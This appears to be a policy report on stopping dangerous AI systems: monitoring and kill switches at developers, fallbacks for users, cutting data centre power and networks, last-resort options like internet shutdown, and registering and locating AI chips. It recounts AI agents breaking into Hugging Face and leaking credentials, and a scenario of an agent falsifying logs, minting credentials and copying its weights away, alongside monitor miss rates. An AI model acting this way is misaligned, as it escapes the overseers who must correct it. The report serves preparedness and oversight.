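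Since the incident, OpenAI has adopted more specific rules. Automated monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity becomes apparent. If responders to the most severe alerts can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also specifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

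An hour would be a large improvement on July, but it may still be too long. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face's internal credentials on their message board 29 minutes after their first hostile upload to the platform. Automatic shutdown would be faster, but false alarms would interrupt legitimate work and tempt engineers to loosen the settings.

This arrangement depends on the monitors detecting an attack. OpenAI reports that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the company had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of attack. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic described running its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught only 8 of the attacks every time and missed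 half of them in all ten trials, according to Axios. Monitoring also takes a lot of compute, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

Some leaders at Anthropic want governments to set rules. In June co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", as MyJoyOnline reported. In September he suggested that kill switches might have to become mandatory. He added that many companies, including Anthropic, already have ways to shut their models down, and that the details of any requirement belong in a wider policy debate. *Anthropic's Jack Clark* (Constantin, 2026) describes a switch that outsiders could check, while *Anthropic'in kurucu ortağından "acil kapatma düğmesinin" zorunlu hale gelebileceği mesajı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) describes one that a third party could use. An inspector who checks a switch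 needs access a few times a year, but an outsider who can operate it needs a permanent connection to the company's systems, which an attacker could try to capture.

An AI company can support a government power to block AI models and still object to how officials use it. On 10 June Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Two days later Anthropic received the order to suspend Fable 5. It complied, but objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that the process was neither transparent nor based on technical facts.

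### Fallbacks for the people who use AI

Fallback systems make a halt less harmful and also faster to order, since officials are likely to hesitate over a halt that disrupts hospitals and businesses. Thousands of separate organisations have to build these systems well in advance.

AI is already very widely used at work. In a 2026 poll of more than 3,400 IT auditors, security staff and similar professionals by the professional association ISACA, 90% said employees in their organisation use AI (IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026)). Only 22% said the returns had met or exceeded expectations, which may mean that many organisations could still manage without AI. That could change as AI goes from being a tool for individual employees to being part of their organisations' underlying systems. Anthropic, for example, has announced partnerships to bring Claude to 50,000 employees of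 the technology firm TCS and, with the IT company DXC, to build it into systems that banks and airlines rely on.

Few of these organisations seem ready for a sudden stop. In the same poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer (ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026)). The poll also found that 39% couldn't say whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI down. Respondents' jobs cover such questions, so their colleagues probably know even less. The poll asked about halting a system on purpose, though. If a government orders a developer to withdraw a system, the organisations using it don't choose when they lose it.

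Along with the results, ISACA (2026) advises organisations to have clear ownership, defined escalation paths, decision authority, fallback options and tested procedures. An organisation should be able to say who can halt an AI-enabled process, under what conditions and how fast. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown by a developer could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it.

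Suppose a hospital's doctors use a model to draft 1,000 clinical notes a day, and each note takes 5 minutes with the model and 15 without it. Losing the model would add 10,000 minutes of work a day, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. The hospital can't hire and train that many people within a week. It could shorten the notes, postpone some appointments or bring in temporary staff, but managers would have to work out beforehand which of these is safe. Hospitals already have paper procedures for computer failures, but those failures usually last hours or days. A halt might last for months, and by then newer staff may never have done the work without the model.

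An organisation would first have to find out where it uses AI. A utility may have bought scheduling or forecasting software without knowing that the software sends requests to a developer's model, and would discover this only when the software failed. Suppliers would have to disclose when their products rely on such a model, which could mean changing many contracts.

Switching to another provider would have worked in June, when the government's order covered two models from one company, but it wouldn't work if a halt covered every frontier model. Even in a narrower halt, the remaining providers might not have enough chips for everyone who switched at once. A better fallback for essential services would be an older, less capable model that authorities had agreed in advance to leave running. The hospital's notes don't require the newest model, and such an exemption would avoid much of the disruption.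 Before the halt, someone would have to choose the exempt models, check that they were safe, and reserve computing power for them.

AI developers also need fallbacks for the models they use for security. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If a halt made those models unavailable, responders would have to find the remaining copies with slower tools and fewer experienced people. A developer could keep an older model for this search, on separate machines and under separate credentials.

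Organisations can find out with little effort how dependent they are on AI by switching it off in one department for a day and seeing what breaks. They would need to repeat the test as they hand over more work, and to run it for a week or longer, because backlogs that are tolerable on the first day may become unmanageable within a week.

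## Cutting off data centres, networks and electricity

A developer can shut down only the copies of a model that it controls. If a copy is running on someone else's machines, or the developer refuses to act, people outside the company have to cut off the building, its network connections or its electricity. Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses to an out-of-control AI. The developer, the firm that deployed the model and the cloud provider control the first three: detecting the problem, revoking the agent's credentials and shutting down the model. Next, the data centre operator can shut down the facility. If that fails, the authorities can try to compel internet carriers and others to disconnect it, and as a last resort the utility, the grid operator or the government can cut its electricity.

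Officials would cut off electricity only after the other responses had failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways those responses could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to act because the system is acting on its own. The system may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it. People may also fail to agree in time that they have lost control.

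A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that investigators can identify. In a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy one terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes, although the copy is useless until the agent finds suitable chips to run it on.

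### The agent on leased servers

The Brown scenario, in which a mid-sized firm's cyber agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, falls in this middle range. By the time a hospital's staff trace the intrusion to a colocation data centre, the less drastic responses have failed. The firm still trusts its falsified logs, and the developer cannot control the agent, which has been creating credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship.

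That leaves the operator of the building. It has received an urgent call from a hospital it has never dealt with, but its customer, the firm, sees nothing wrong and has a lease that probably promises uninterrupted power. If the operator cuts off the firm and the hospital is mistaken, the firm may sue, so a cautious manager would ask for a court order.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that when private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough, because grid rules make no provision for an industrial site that might urgently need to be disconnected, or for computing in one building that could hurt people thousands of miles away. A court might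 eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

Even a lawful order could fail. The white paper lists five failure modes, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent might also be using compute outside US jurisdiction, where an American utility cannot cut the power.

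### Switching off racks and closing network routes

A data centre operator that wants to help can easily cut the power, because it knows which racks the firm leases and controls the circuits that feed them. A technician can open the breakers by hand, and many operators can also switch off individual outlets remotely. These switches sit between the backup supply and the servers, so generators can't keep the agent running. Many server rooms also have an emergency power-off button, mainly for firefighters, which cuts both grid and battery power, but pressing it would black out every tenant in the room.

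The operator should unplug the racks from the network before it cuts their power, or at the same moment. An agent that notices some of its servers losing power could use the others to copy itself out of the data centre.

Closing the network from outside the building is much harder. A colocation data centre may connect to dozens of carriers, and its tenants may have private links to one another and to other sites. Colgan and colleagues think the legal powers to compel so many private firms are ill-suited, untested or both. If a building has 20 routes and the authorities have an independent 95% chance of closing each one within an hour, they have only a 36% chance of closing all 20 within that hour.

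Closing most routes can still help, depending on which remain. At 10 megabits per second, a speed typical of a weak mobile connection, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days. Responders could use that time to find the last route. But a slow connection is enough for an agent to send instructions to copies of itself already running elsewhere.

### How data centres survive a power cut

Data centres already have equipment that keeps them running when they lose grid power. When the voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over instantly. Most of these systems switch the load to batteries until a backup generator starts. Others use the energy stored in a heavy spinning flywheel until a diesel engine starts. Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the facility "keeps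 computing without dropping a transaction".

On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a high-voltage power line in Virginia out of service, according to PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The grid's protective equipment handled the fault properly, but data centres across the area disconnected themselves and switched to backup power. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group to do the same. In all, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts left the grid without warning, the largest such event PJM has had. Events in July 2024 and February 2025 involved about 1,500 megawatts each.

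The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, investigated the event of July 2024. According to its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a failure on a power line caused six dips in voltage within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Some data centres had equipment that moved the building to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it to the grid by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours, although the utility had not disconnected any of it.

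If an official had ordered a utility to cut off those data centres, they would likewise have run on their own power. In July 2026 the US Energy Department asked East Coast data centres to do this, to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Backup batteries usually last for minutes, but operators often store enough diesel to run generators for one to three days at full load and have contracts for more. A 100-megawatt site burns roughly 650,000 litres a day, or about 20 tanker loads, so it would run out of fuel within days if the authorities stopped deliveries. If most of the servers were idle, the fuel would last longer. A two-day supply would last about 20 days if the load fell to a tenth and the operator shut down the generators it no longer needed. A power cut may stop a training cluster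 sooner, since some operators could give such clusters less backup because training can restart from a saved checkpoint.

Some sites don't depend on the grid. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines are powering SpaceXAI's expansion. Stopping turbines from outside means cutting off their gas, which involves a different company, and perhaps a different legal power, than cutting off grid electricity. More sites may follow. IFP, a US technology policy think tank, describes data centres going "behind the meter" (generating their own power) when they can't get a grid connection quickly enough.

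Disconnecting many sites at once could also harm everyone else on the grid. On 22 July the total load on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, nearly 4%, and grid operators had to reduce generation quickly. They brought the system back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 that NERC's standards allow. A national halt might remove several times as much load, even if data centre operators switched off their own racks. Grid operators would therefore need a schedule for shutting sites down in stages, and another for bringing them back after the halt, because NERC warns that large loads returning together can also disturb the grid.

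### RAND's last resorts

Cutting off one building would accomplish little if an AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with global reach. He assumed that the AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, so extreme damage might be acceptable. Even so, he found that none of the three was likely to be reliable.

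A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an **electromagnetic pulse** that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components connected to it.

Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one detonation would exceed 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

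Nobody knows how many computers the pulse would disable. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to power lines, which could cut off the AI's electricity but would also cut off people's. It would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer thinks the pulse may not be viable, and that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better if the targets are known.

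Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet worldwide, which governments could combine. The first targets the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share the addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone providers withdrew their routes at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control almost all these providers at once, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up routes through smaller networks.

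Another target is the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which makes this method more practical politically. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and avoid using names.

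The third way is to physically disable undersea cables and internet exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to one another. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some. A complete disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it impossible to do quickly enough to be useful.

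All three methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

**Specialised counter-AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds, both speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the compute it could find on scattered devices. But to succeed, the hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI, and its makers could then lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks counter-AI is more likely to work than the other measures. Building it would require research that could take an unpredictable amount of time, and it would need testing against realistic opponents before anyone released it.

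These measures do so much damage because they substitute for information and agreements that nobody prepared. Officials have to attack all the machines if they don't know which ones the AI is on, and they have to act alone if they have no arrangements abroad, which is especially dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. Vermeer argues that coordination before a crisis would allow rapid local, regional and national responses instead.

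Much smaller disruptions already do damage. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, United and Delta airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, the cause appears to have been efforts to patch software flaws that AI had found, not an attack. The damage from a crude cut-off will also grow as essential services use more AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A utility under attack from one AI, for example, might depend on another AI in the same data centre to keep its own systems running.

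Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Only work done beforehand helps with the impossible kind, and Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience to restrict what an AI could attack. Shutting down facilities can work when control can still be regained, if people prepare the shutdown while the dangerous system is still in a few known buildings.

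### What would make facility shutdown dependable

Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Five preparations would help with carrying it out. The lead times in the table are rough estimates for work at an ordinary pace.

| Preparation | What it involves | Lead time | What takes the time |
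|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | A list of people at operators, carriers, utilities and fuel suppliers who can act at any hour | Weeks for the largest sites, months for the rest | Finding the right person at each firm |
| Contract terms | A right to suspend a tenant in a defined emergency, with protection for an operator acting in good faith | Months for new leases, years for old ones | Waiting for existing leases to expire |
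| Remote disconnects | Secure switches for each tenant's power and network links | Weeks where the equipment exists, one to two years elsewhere | Fitting equipment in buildings that can't easily stop work |
| Generator rules | A tested way to stop backup power from restoring servers that the authorities have cut off | Two to three years | Writing the rules and redesigning electrical systems |
| Drills | Rehearsals from the first call to the confirmed shutdown | Weeks for a discussion exercise, months for a live test | Getting the other parts ready and protecting other tenants |

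**Contacts** are the cheapest part and are useful even without the others. The list needs names and numbers, and the people on it need a way to check that a caller is genuine. An AI that can imitate a voice could order the shutdown of a rival's data centre or cancel a real order. A code agreed in advance, or a call back to a known number, would make both harder. Officials could draw up the list now for known sites, but not for data centres that do not appear in any register.

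With different **contract terms**, the operator in the Brown scenario could have acted without waiting for a judge. The lease could have allowed it to disconnect a tenant for 24 hours on a credible report from a named authority. The clause would need a quick way for the tenant to object, since a competitor could make a false report. A large operator could add such a clause to its standard lease within months, but tenants with long leases would have little reason to accept it before renewal unless the operator offered something in return.

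**Remote disconnects** save the time a technician would need to reach the right rack, which matters most at sites with few staff at night. But an attacker who took control of these switches at many data centres could shut them all down at once, with effects on the grid like those of July 2026 or worse. Operators could require two people to approve any large disconnection. At a small site with staff always present, a labelled breaker and a written procedure may work just as well.

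Generator rules should apply mainly to buildings devoted to AI. In a shared building, stopping the generators would cut off other tenants' systems, such as a hospital's records, along with the dangerous agent. It would be better to disconnect the racks of the tenant running the agent and leave the backup supply alone. At a dedicated site, the rules could require a single control that disconnects the computing equipment from the grid, the batteries and the generators while leaving fire protection on.

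Grid regulators have been working on the opposite problem, data centres that disconnect too readily, and their progress gives an idea of how long such rules take. The first large Virginia event, in July 2024, gave them their first clear warning. After the event of July 2026, PJM expected national requirements for data centres to stay connected during minor faults to arrive in 2027, at least two and a half years after that warning. Savalia writes that some of the necessary changes only require adjusting settings, while others are design changes that take several years. Some installed equipment can't meet the requirements at all.

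Rules are easier to apply to data centres before they are connected to the grid. David Souder of PJM said of the new grid requirements that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on". The same is true of shutdown controls. IFP has proposed giving AI data centres faster access to power in exchange for better security, and governments could add a tested disconnect to the terms. A faster grid connection is the most valuable thing governments can offer a developer in a hurry. Each large site that opens without such terms will probably need a costly refit later.

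**Drills** would reveal which of the other preparations work. RAND has already run an exercise four times in which participants played the senior national security officials who advise the US president and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). A facility drill would test people further down the chain of command. An official would call an operator at three in the morning, and an observer would time how long racks volunteered for the test took to lose both network and power. The team would then cut the grid supply and check that the generators did not bring the racks back. An operator could run the first such test on its own machines within weeks, before any law requires it.

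## Knowing where the chips are

Phone numbers, disconnects and drills help only with data centres that officials know about. To halt AI across a whole country, officials would need a register listing where the AI chips are, how many each site has, and who owns and uses them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping training runs above a set size. To support the register, the paper proposes a chain of custody, which records every transfer of a chip, and know-your-customer checks, in which sellers establish who a buyer is.

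### How a register goes out of date

A register loses accuracy whenever someone moves a chip without reporting it. If one chip in ten moves unrecorded each year, about 27% of the entries will be wrong after three years (1 − 0.9³).

In October 2026 Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who explained that chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips that US companies sell abroad, so American investigators have trouble noticing a diversion or stepping in.

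Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, but nobody knows how much of the trade they represent. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to map three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Universities buy some of the chips, and others go through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

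Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has changed its account of whether its chips are being smuggled. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Caro (2026) argues in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that the company grew by selling to everyone, without needing to know where its chips ended up.

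Some chips are between owners or countries for months. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. If the register still placed them in Hong Kong after they had left, officials who went to the warehouse would not find them.

### Sales records and cloud customers

Sales records are the quickest place to start. Only a few companies design most advanced AI chips, so a government with authority over them could order them to hand over their records and probably have the first files within a week or two. It could then request records from server manufacturers and large distributors. Within weeks, officials would know roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them. They would still not be able to track resold and smuggled chips, and the United States couldn't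 order Chinese designers to hand over their records.

Governments can also follow shipments. US authorities have hidden location trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. This can expose a smuggling ring, but nobody could follow millions of chips this way. Satellite positioning also isn't fully reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that thieves who steal data centre equipment in transit have faked GPS signals.

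Registering new chips is easier than tracing old ones, and new chips soon provide most of the compute. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, a register that started today and recorded only new chips, but all of them, would cover about 68% of compute after one year and 90% after two. If a government waited for an alarm before starting the register, it would cover almost none of the compute this way, because few new chips would arrive before the halt had to take effect.

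Cloud providers know who uses their chips, which chip sellers often don't. A recent rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, gives cloud providers a reason to keep better records. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round the controls by renting chips in third countries. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, and that linked data centres count together. An H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so about 760 of them reach the limit.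 Data centres that already provided this much had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

To comply, operators have to find out who their large customers are and where those customers' parent companies are headquartered. Officials could use the same information in a halt. Within weeks of an alarm, the big cloud providers could also list their sites and largest customers from billing records. Those lists would leave out companies that run their own chips, customers who sublet capacity, and much of what happens in colocation data centres, whose operators may not know which chips their tenants have installed.

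### Inspectors, satellites and electricity bills

Inspectors can check a site's entry in the register by sampling its servers instead of counting every chip. If 5% of the servers listed for a data centre are missing, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A small team could do this in a day or two if it had a right of entry and could read each chip's identity electronically. Looking at the servers isn't enough because a case may be empty.

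Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. A government could inspect several dozen of its largest known sites within weeks, but inspectors can't visit sites they don't know about.

Satellite images and electricity records can reveal some of those sites. Large AI data centres need rows of cooling equipment and their own substations, which are visible from above. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, already uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of the biggest sites. Utilities know their largest customers and could probably list, within days, everyone drawing more than 20 megawatts. Analysts would then have to separate AI data centres from ordinary ones, cryptocurrency mines and factories.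 Utilities' records would also miss sites that generate their own power, although satellite images might show their turbines.

### Timing a chip's reply

A location check over the internet could show that a chip is still roughly where the register places it. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, while the server times the exchange. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favoured this method and judged it much less precise than GPS but hard to fake.

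The check works because no signal can outrun light, which travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,800 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. The true distance is probably shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

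All these delays make a chip look farther away than it is. An operator can add delay but can't remove the time light needs to travel the distance, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one proves little about its location. This evidence depends on protecting the chip's key, because anyone who extracts the key can have a computer near the server answer for a chip in another country.

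Even a reply within one millisecond shows only that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server, an area of about 70,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of the Republic of Ireland. Several servers can narrow this down, because the chip must be where their circles overlap, but they won't identify a building and may not even show which side of a border the chip is on. Central Hong Kong is about 30 kilometres from Shenzhen, and light covers that distance and back in 0.2 milliseconds, a difference that ordinary network delays can easily hide. Enforcers of export controls can often manage with this precision because they mainly want to know whether a chip has left for China, but officials carrying out a halt need the chip's address.

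CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compared timed checks with other methods, including video and mail inspections, inventory software and GPS. Only timed checks and physical inspections met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks did. The study recommends using timed checks to generate leads and sending inspectors to follow them up.

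CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and an independent organisation to run the servers. Otherwise, each owner would have to report on its own chips, and that duty could lapse at the next sale. According to the study, location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

One problem during a halt is that a chip that has been switched off doesn't reply to the server's checks. Before a halt, a missing reply can warn that someone has moved or disconnected a chip. Once a halt begins, thousands of chips will stop replying because their operators are obeying, and the server can't distinguish them from chips that someone has taken offline to use in secret. The checks are therefore most valuable before a halt, when they keep the register accurate. Once it begins, inspectors would have to confirm that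 chips that don't reply are off.

Within weeks of an alarm, a government might get timed checks working for newer chips at a few cooperative cloud firms. It would get no replies from chips without a protected key or from owners who refused. A fuller system would take longer. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls a method near-term if governments could have it working in about a year. With six months' warning, governments would need to have started on even these methods before the alarm.

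### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act, a bill that could start the larger system, has been before the US Congress since May 2025. It gained urgency in March 2026, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Negotiators have since added it to the annual defence bill, whose text came out on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

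The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose timed checks, but it could also accept periodic audits or other methods. An earlier draft, from the House Rules Committee (2025), would also let some US-headquartered companies certify that they still had all their chips. Rehman objects that a year is far too long but notes that the department could move faster.

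If the act became law in December 2026 on those terms, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. The quoted provision covers chips that go to foreign countries or change hands within them, so it wouldn't help the US government locate chips inside the United States. A president who wanted to halt American AI development would need a separate domestic register, which should be easier to build because US companies and data centres are subject to US law.

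In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from an interview in MIT Technology Review, relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

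Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence service already does part of the job, using a small program on each server to report the health, location and identity of that server's chips. The service was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require it for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they could verify their chips' locations for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, while the stockpile reported in Hong Kong is several times that size. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* says the location feature came first to Blackwell, a newer generation of chips.

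Smugglers have no reason to install the program, but if Nvidia knows which chips it sold to a neocloud, investigators can start with any that never report. In an emergency, the service could give officials a current inventory of participating companies' chips within hours, if Nvidia had already agreed to share it.

### Large training sites and small running sites

The most powerful AI sites hold a very large share of the chips that a training halt has to control. By the early 2026 standards that Tavenner uses, the 450,000 smuggled chips amount to only one or two leading AI supercomputers. Officials could therefore reach hundreds of thousands of chips by finding one large site.

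Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The table assumes H200 chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a model with one terabyte of weights that runs on 16 chips, and a training run that would occupy 100,000 chips for three months. The figures are rough and don't account for practical problems such as slow links between chips.

| Chips at the site | Power | Copies of the model it could run | Time to complete the training run |
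|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kilowatts | 1 | 1,560 years |
| 760 | 1.1 megawatts | 47 | 33 years |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 625 | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 6,250 | 3 months |

Officials who want to stop a training run of this size can ignore a site with 760 chips, but at 16 chips per copy, that site could run 47 copies of an escaped model. A single copy needs about as much electricity as 20 American homes, which is too little for a satellite to detect or a utility to notice. The smuggled chips could run about 28,000 copies if they were all as capable as H200s.

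The length of the register depends on which of these sites a government includes. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a common proposal to regulate clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H200s. Relatively few sites are that large, and a government could list most of those on its territory within weeks. The BIS limit of about 760 H200s would add many more sites, including some in rented rooms and ordinary office buildings. Listing those would take much longer, and the list would change every week.

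For small sites, investigators would probably begin with the escaped model's network traffic instead of the register. Once they had traced an address to a building, they could use the register to look up whose chips were there and whom to call. Even an incomplete register would save time here, but it would be much weaker evidence that no other copies existed.

### Objections to tracking

A register of chips needs both locations and users' names. Officials can't cut off a customer's chips until they know where those chips are, but a location alone doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving a US cloud company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Some critics think location therefore reveals too little to justify the trouble of tracking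 it, and the article concludes that tracking at scale would need a level of international cooperation that doesn't exist.

Location checks also raise worries about privacy and security. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts that in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing claims that someone could track the chips or disable them remotely. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that timed checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. The design partly supports this. A server needs only a signed number and a time, which reveal nothing about the chip's computations, and it can locate the chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres.

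But any new software that answers messages from outside gives attackers another target. Owners will also trust a location check more if it can't switch off the chip, so governments may have to keep it separate from any system in which chips refuse to run without permission. The register needs protection too, since a list of every important data centre would be useful to saboteurs and to an AI looking for somewhere to copy itself.

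Honest sellers worry about delays. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a base in Malaysia, complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rule. But he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Governments could formally offer faster export approval to buyers who accept checks.

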